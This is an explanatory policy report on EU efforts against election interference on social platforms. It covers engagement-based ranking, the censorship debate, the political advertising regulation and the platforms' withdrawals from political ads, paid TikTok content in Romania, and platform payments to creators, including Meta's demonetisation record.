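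For Germany's 2025 election, Geese reproduces a chart that compares the share of posts on X by 436 politicians from eight parties with their share of appearances in the "For You" feed. A party that wrote 10% of the posts and received 30% of the appearances would have three times its proportional reach. That could mean that X favoured the party, or that the party had more followers or wrote posts that people reacted to more. The same problem applies to the claim about Poland. To blame X's owner, researchers would have to show that the gap remains among posts with similar audiences and engagement, or find evidence that staff had changed the ranking.

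Geese claims more specifically that in Romania, TikTok downranked all political content except that of the candidate whom the bots supported. She does not provide the internal data that could confirm this. If TikTok did limit the reach of political posts but failed to recognise one candidate's posts as political, the limit would have helped him. That would be TikTok's fault, but it would not be deliberate favouritism. It would also make the later work on detecting political accounts more important than the extra moderators.

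### The case for restricting engagement-based ranking

Geese argues that ranking by engagement is easy for bot networks to exploit, and that it rewards material that enrages users and destroys their trust. She wants the Commission to finish its investigations of TikTok and X, and to open a new one into whether ranking on X, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube gives disinformation more reach than journalism. The claim about bots is well founded, because any ranking that counts reactions gives people a reason to fake them. Her claim about anger needs other evidence, because the studies of party bias measure whose posts appear, not how those posts make people feel.

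The committee's final report proposes using the DSA's risk rules to limit engagement-based recommender systems, according to *EU:s demokratisköld* (Alexandersson, 2026), a critical summary by a Swedish civil liberties writer. The report also calls for "due prominence" for independent media and "verified sources", and for measures to stop people profiting from disinformation. The Brussels Times reported that members want platforms to respond faster to bot interference during elections.

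If a feed relied less on reactions from strangers, A would gain much less from the 50 fake accounts in the example, whatever A's politics. Giving verified sources extra prominence would boost selected publishers but leave the fake accounts' influence in place. Those publishers have an obvious interest in the boost, and *News publishers react to European Parliament’s committee report* (2026), from their association News Media Europe, welcomed the call for greater prominence for trusted news.

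Restricting engagement signals also has drawbacks. A feed showing only posts from accounts that users already follow would be harder for bots to exploit, but it would also protect established politicians, because new candidates would struggle to reach strangers. A chronological feed would give more visibility to accounts that post most often.

When a journalist asked whether the EU should force companies to switch off their recommender algorithms, Virkkunen did not answer directly and spoke about transparency instead, according to Agora's *Charting a path through the digital world*.

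The Commission took a stronger position on 6 November 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breached the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. TikTok can still contest the findings.

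Unlike the Romanian allegations, this case concerns mental health, but its methods are relevant to elections. Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. However, showing that a feed repeats one kind of video is easier than showing why it favours one candidate. The Commission's two other preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 dealt with addictive design and minors' accounts, so neither helps with the election case.

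### The censorship objection

Opponents say that restricting ranking gives officials control over political speech. Beata Szydło, who followed the committee's report for the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), accepted that foreign interference was a serious threat. But she warned that giving the Commission a supervisory role could make the remedy "more dangerous than the disease itself", according to the ECR Group's *Defending democracy starts with respecting democratic responsibility*. Petra Steger, of Austria's far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), went further after the plenary vote. In the FPÖ's *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026), she described an ever denser system for monitoring, judging and influencing political information.

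Alexandersson supports action against covert foreign operations, but objects that the report also covers domestic disinformation and would influence which lawful content people see. Someone would have to decide which sources count as verified and what counts as disinformation. He also worries that platforms could use assessments from EU-funded fact-checkers to decide how visible a post should be.

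Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee accuse the Commission of a ten-year campaign to censor speech worldwide. Their report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), draws on internal documents that the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. In one email, Google staff wrote that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining the EU's voluntary initiatives. TikTok wrote in another document that changes to its global content rules were mainly to comply with the DSA. Commission staff also asked platforms about promoting and demoting content during the pandemic, so the pressure extended to ranking.

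The documents are good evidence that the Commission pressed companies and that at least one company changed its rules worldwide. They are much weaker evidence for the staff's conclusion that the Commission can now "comprehensively suppress" narratives that threaten its power, because a company can change its rules to comply with a law without officials having chosen which political views to disfavor.

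*EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a session of the internal market committee on 25 February 2026 at which several targets of US visa bans answered the charge of censorship. Former commissioner Thierry Breton said that the DSA applies Europe's existing speech rules online, "not more, not less". Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index said that her organisation assesses risks in advertising markets and does not police speech. Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, objected that the House report had removed the names of platform employees but kept those of campaigners and Commission staff. All three had a personal stake, and Republicans cite a letter Breton wrote to Elon Musk in 2024 as proof of censorship.

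Breton's reply holds for illegal content but doesn't answer Alexandersson, because the DSA's rules on systemic risk also cover lawful posts. In the November case against TikTok, the Commission deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against the platform's own rules.

The better reply is that a platform's ranking is never neutral. Geese says the present system protects the freedom of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the Chinese government to manipulate opinion, not the freedom of users. Her wording implies an intent that the feed studies can't prove, but companies do choose the ranking weights, and voters have no say in them. A rule could let users choose what they see, or discount fake reactions, without officials judging political views. Regnier likewise says the Commission wants election results to reflect only the will of voters and does not favour any candidate.

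That defence does not cover "due prominence" for verified sources, because somebody has to draw up the list or set the criteria, and governments could be tempted to favour friendly media. It is the committee's ranking proposal most exposed to the censorship objection. The issue will return when the EU reviews its audiovisual media law. The KIDS Act, a separate Commission proposal from September 2026, avoids the problem by barring platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, but it would not change the feeds of adult voters.

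## Political advertising and paid political content

Campaigns can buy adverts from platforms or pay influencers to praise their candidates, rather than wait for a recommender system to pick up their videos. Platforms also share revenue with people who post popular videos, some of which are political. EU law on political advertising covers the adverts and the paid influencers, but largely leaves out the revenue sharing.

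### What counts as political advertising

Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, political advertising means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or spreading a message, normally for payment, through in-house work or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must either come from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a member of a government, or be "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, how people vote, or the making of a law or regulation.

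*Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing requested by the EUDS committee, explains that a message must meet both the "liable" and the "designed" conditions to count as political advertising. A message that happens to sway an election does not count if nobody designed it to do so. The regulation also excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity and content under a news outlet's editorial responsibility. It does not deal with whether an advert is true.

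A party's paid advert is clearly political advertising, whether or not it mentions the vote, because the party is a political actor.

Whether a charity's climate advert counts as political depends on its wording. An advert that describes worsening heatwaves and asks for donations is probably not political, but one that asks people to tell their MEPs to back a climate law before Thursday's vote almost certainly is. An advert urging people to "put the climate first" a week before an election is much harder to classify. A platform's reviewer can consider whether it has a "clear and substantive link" to politics, the test in the Commission's guidelines, but that test does not settle the case.

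An influencer's post for a candidate counts as political advertising if the campaign provides money or benefits such as free travel or event tickets in return. If the influencer hides this arrangement, the post is still a political advert and the influencer has broken the labelling rules. The platform is the publisher only if someone also pays it to carry that particular post. Even when it is not the publisher, the DSA requires it to handle a complaint that the post is an illegal advert.

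A viral political video that earns its maker a share of platform revenue will usually fall outside the regulation, because no sponsor ordered it and a maker who speaks only for themselves is expressing a personal opinion. If a party made the video, it could count as in-house advertising, but a label naming who paid for it would probably not show that the platform was paying the party.

### What advertisers, publishers and platforms must do

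| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Sponsor (the advertiser) | Declare whether the advert is political and whether the sponsor may lawfully buy it; supply accurate information |
| Provider of advertising services, such as an agency | Ask for that declaration, keep records for seven years, and answer requests from authorities, researchers and journalists |
| Publisher, such as a newspaper or a paid influencer | Label the advert, disclose whether the money came from outside the EU, let people report violations, and send online adverts to a European repository within 72 hours |
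| Very large online platform acting as publisher | Meet the publisher's duties, but put the advert in the repository and the platform's own archive immediately, and keep it there for seven years after the advert ends |

Advertisers also may not use personal data to target political adverts at anyone they can reasonably tell is at least a year below voting age. A service must still offer an equivalent version to people who refuse to let it use their data for political adverts.

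Small businesses, including many influencers, have lighter duties. In the last month before an election, they must answer an authority's questions before the vote only "where possible", so the authority might not learn who paid for a post until after the vote.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover, but the regulation sets no minimum. Ireland matters most because Google, Meta, TikTok and X have their EU headquarters there. It has divided enforcement among its electoral commission, media regulator and data protection authority. Irish law also allows a daily penalty for continuing violations, but caps it at €1,000, a very small sum for any of the four companies.

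The EUDS committee held a hearing on these rules on 3 June 2025, four months before they applied in full. The hearing's full title, as listed in the European Movement's *Weekly European Agenda 02/06/2025* (2025), describes foreign manipulation and disinformation as "systemic risks to electoral processes and public discourse". According to WKO's newsletter, the regulation promised more transparency, but concerns about its implementation persisted. The newsletter does not name any speakers.

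### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts

Google announced on 14 November 2024 that it would stop serving political advertising in the EU, citing "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties". Meta announced in July 2025 that it would do the same that October. Bressanelli and Bernardi trace both decisions to the companies' objections to the definition of political advertising. Campaigns lost a tool they had used widely. In the 2024 European elections, national parties spent about €9 million on more than 30,000 adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

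TikTok has banned political advertising since 2019, so the regulation did not prompt its ban. Twitter, now X, also banned political advertising worldwide in 2019, but began lifting the ban in 2023, starting in the United States. Outsiders have difficulty checking what advertising X sells in the EU. The Commission fined the company €120 million under the DSA, partly because its advertising archive did not meet the rules on transparency and access.

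Google and Meta first argue that the definition covers far more than election adverts, and they are right. Civil society groups also fear that the rules will cover ordinary advocacy, while advertising associations worry that they will affect companies that support a social cause. The guidelines exclude purely commercial messages, but Bressanelli and Bernardi find the criteria for issue adverts ad hoc and hard to apply.

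Google also argues that it would be difficult to identify adverts on such a wide range of issues reliably and at scale. Critics doubt this, given the company's resources. Sponsors have to declare which adverts are political, which helps with identification, but a charity may be unsure whether its adverts count, and a campaign can lie. The main weakness in Google's argument is that a ban requires much the same sorting, since Meta has to recognise political adverts to keep them off Facebook.

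The companies' complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger. Authorities in 27 countries could interpret the definition differently, and the Commission published its final guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full and after both companies had made their decisions. But the regulation allows for honest mistakes. A publisher that discovers a faulty label must make "best efforts" to correct it and does not automatically have to take the advert down.

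Even if the definition is too broad, it clearly covers adverts from parties and candidates. Google and Meta could have kept selling those while turning away doubtful issue adverts. They would still have run some issue adverts by mistake, but that can happen under a ban too. This suggests that the cost of the new duties mattered as well as the definition.

Meta discussed the regulation with Parliament's internal market committee on 16 October 2025, six days after the regulation took full effect. The European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that Sandro Gozi, the liberal MEP who had steered the regulation through Parliament, raised concerns about Meta's withdrawal. He defended the law as a way to prevent scandals like Cambridge Analytica, in which a consultancy collected the data of about 87 million Facebook users for political targeting.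 In March 2026 Commissioner Michael McGrath told Parliament that the regulation does not ban political advertising and that the Commission was monitoring the effects of the companies' decisions.

National media regulators have suggested that each country publish a list of political topics before a vote. The list would give platforms clearer guidance, but a government could shape it to burden its critics. In the committee's own briefing, Bressanelli and Bernardi recommend reconsidering whether the law should cover issue adverts at all, and so partly accept the companies' objection.

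### What happened after the withdrawals

The Commission's election guidelines recommend that platforms that ban political adverts have efficient systems for enforcing the ban. Political adverts kept appearing during the campaign for Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, including some that got past the bans and ran before anyone identified them as political. Bressanelli and Bernardi do not give a count, so it is unclear whether the bans stopped most political adverts or only a few.

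A political advert that evades a ban can be less transparent than one the platform sells openly, because it runs without a political label or a notice about who paid. Campaigns that obey the ban may pay influencers instead, and those payments are harder to trace than spending through an advertising account.

Researchers also lost historical records. When Google left the market, it removed seven years of EU political adverts from its public archive. Journalists had used such archives to see who was advertising and what advertisers told different groups of voters. The regulation did not require Google to delete these records, and the company's objections to future duties do not explain why it did.

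The European repository is meant to collect online political adverts in one place. The Commission adopted technical rules for it in April 2026, but it was not yet running when Bressanelli and Bernardi wrote their briefing in May. They want the Commission to insist that the repository also include adverts that evade a platform's ban. Otherwise a platform could avoid the regulation's transparency duties just by banning political adverts in name only. The Commission has more influence over the repository than over labels, because it enforces the repository duties on platforms directly.

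### Paid content on TikTok in Romania

The Romanian case had already shown that a platform's ban may not keep out political advertising. In December 2024, TikTok told the internal market committee that it did not allow political advertising. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later told Parliament's industry committee that "there was indeed paid content and political advertising, contrary to what TikTok claimed", according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism*.

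Virkkunen's statement does not make clear who received the money. Campaigners may have paid influencers directly while TikTok sold no political adverts, which would fit the French agency VIGINUM's findings about covert payments. In that case, TikTok's description of its own sales would be correct, but users would still have watched paid political content without knowing it. If TikTok itself sold political adverts, its account of its own business would be wrong, which is a more serious charge. Agence Europe's report contains no evidence to settle the question.

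The regulation's labelling duties did not yet apply during that election, but an influencer in the same position would now have to label the post and name the sponsor. This duty makes hidden payments easier to punish, but someone still has to find them. The committee's draft report drew on the Romanian case to call for more study of influencers, including those with small followings, and for transparency standards for people who post political content online.

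### When the platform pays

According to What to Fix (2025), the group's Victoire Rio told the committee's hearing on generative AI on 17 July 2025 that platforms were paying out billions of euros a year without oversight, and financing harmful actors in the process. The group's best-known estimate, from *Social Media Monetization 2025* (2025), is more than $20 billion, shared among millions of accounts. That total includes payments for cooking videos and football clips as well as political content, so it does not show how much money goes to political manipulation.

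Participation in these programmes has grown quickly. Facebook had more than 5 million accounts in its programmes in May 2025, up from fewer than 500,000 in early 2023, according to What to Fix's *New Incentives, Evolving Threats* (2025). The group argues that platforms competing for content sign up accounts too fast to check them properly.

Rio also described phone farms, which are banks of phones that an operator controls remotely. Each phone can look like a separate user, and operators can rent access and run a campaign from a laptop. Because platforms pay for engagement, a farm can help fund itself. For example, if a platform pays €1 for every 1,000 views and the farm can generate them for 60 cents, the operator makes 40 cents. The fake views may also lead the recommender system to show the video to real people. If the platform detects the fraud before paying, the operator loses the 60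 cents.

X evidently considers this kind of fraud a real problem. In May 2025 it sued a group of people from Vietnam over automation and fraud in its revenue-sharing programme, according to What to Fix's *DSA Risk Assessments*.

Rio made four proposals:

- Platforms should assess and reduce the risks of their payment programmes under the DSA.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms' market power, should guarantee publishers fair access to these programmes.
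- Platforms should disclose far more about whom they pay and how they enforce their rules.
- The EU should outlaw the sale of tools for inauthentic automation.

The DSA proposal would be the easiest to carry out, because the Act already covers risks from the design and use of a service. A ban on automation tools would need careful drafting, because campaigns and newspapers legitimately schedule posts with software, and app developers test their products on large numbers of phones. The proposal on fair access is mainly about publishers' income and would do little against interference.

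Sarah Murphy Madia, the group's policy lead, returned to the committee on 13 October 2025 with more detailed transparency proposals. What to Fix (2025) reports that she wanted a searchable archive of paid accounts and a notice on every account's profile showing whether the platform was paying it. Platforms would also publish their payment rules, how often they cut accounts off and how many appeals succeeded. The group had built a prototype archive for Facebook and Instagram from six years of Meta's lists. Meta was the only company that disclosed who was in its programmes, which also made it the easiest to criticise.

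The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 27 October 2025* (2025), written for the advertising industry, reports broad agreement at that session on stronger EU oversight, as well as concern about the blurred line between commercial and political advertising. The newsletter names only What to Fix, so the agreement may not have included anyone from a platform.

### Meta's response and the evidence on payments

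Meta's main public response came before Rio's hearing and addressed an earlier allegation that Facebook may have paid pages linked to Russian state media and other entities under EU sanctions. Meta did not answer What to Fix directly, but it told newspapers in June 2025 that a page's appearance on its partner list did not prove that the page had received money, and that its sanctions controls still applied to listed pages.

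The distinction is valid, but What to Fix's *What Meta Said, and What We’re Saying Back* (2025) raises a good question about it. Under Meta's rules, a page without a payout account loses its earnings after six months, yet several sanctioned pages stayed on the list longer. Either Meta had accepted payout details for these pages or it kept them in the programme without such details. Meta removed the remaining pages on 15 June without explaining why. The evidence shows that Meta failed to screen partners, but not that money reached them.

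What to Fix's later study *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) tested whether Meta stops paying accounts that repeatedly spread falsehoods, as its own policies provide and as it has committed to do under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. For the study, the Bosnian fact-checkers Raskrinkavanje selected 290 Facebook pages that they had fact-checked at least ten times and compared the dates of their "false" ratings with the dates when each page was in a payment programme.

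Only 51 of the pages had ever been in a programme. Meta may have rejected the others, or they may never have applied. Of the pages that lost access to payments, 84% regained it, and more than half of the restrictions ended within a month. One page with 464 fact-checks was invited to join a new programme. Meta did not answer the group's questions before publication.

This is good evidence that Meta enforced its rules inconsistently against a group of persistent offenders. It is weaker evidence about the EU, because all the pages came from a Bosnian fact-checker's files, although people in Croatia ran at least 13 of them. The 84% figure also comes from a small group, since at most 51 pages could have lost payments.

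### The committee's proposals on advertising and income

According to EPD, the committee's final report calls on platforms to publish their payments to content creators at least once a year. It also calls for influencers to follow standards similar to those for journalists and to be open about sponsorship and money from platforms. On advertising, the draft report had asked for full implementation of the existing digital rules.

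Annual disclosure would help researchers and tax authorities, but it could come many months after an election. Showing an account's payment status on its profile, as Murphy Madia suggests, would give voters information before they vote. In *Democracy at Risk* (2026), What to Fix also proposed extending the political advertising regulation to platform payments that appear to benefit political actors, and alerting election authorities during a campaign. The extension would cover a party that earns money from a viral video. EPD does not list it among the report's proposals.

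The report also calls for cutting off income from disinformation and correcting wrongful suspensions that could hurt vulnerable media outlets. These aims can conflict. Suspending payments after one disputed fact-check could ruin a small newsroom, but waiting for thirty "false" ratings, as Meta did with some pages in the Bosnian study, means a persistent offender keeps getting paid. What to Fix suggests suspensions that get longer with each offence, human review before payments resume, and an independent appeal. That would protect newsrooms better than a single automatic cut-off, but platforms would need to hire enough people to review cases.
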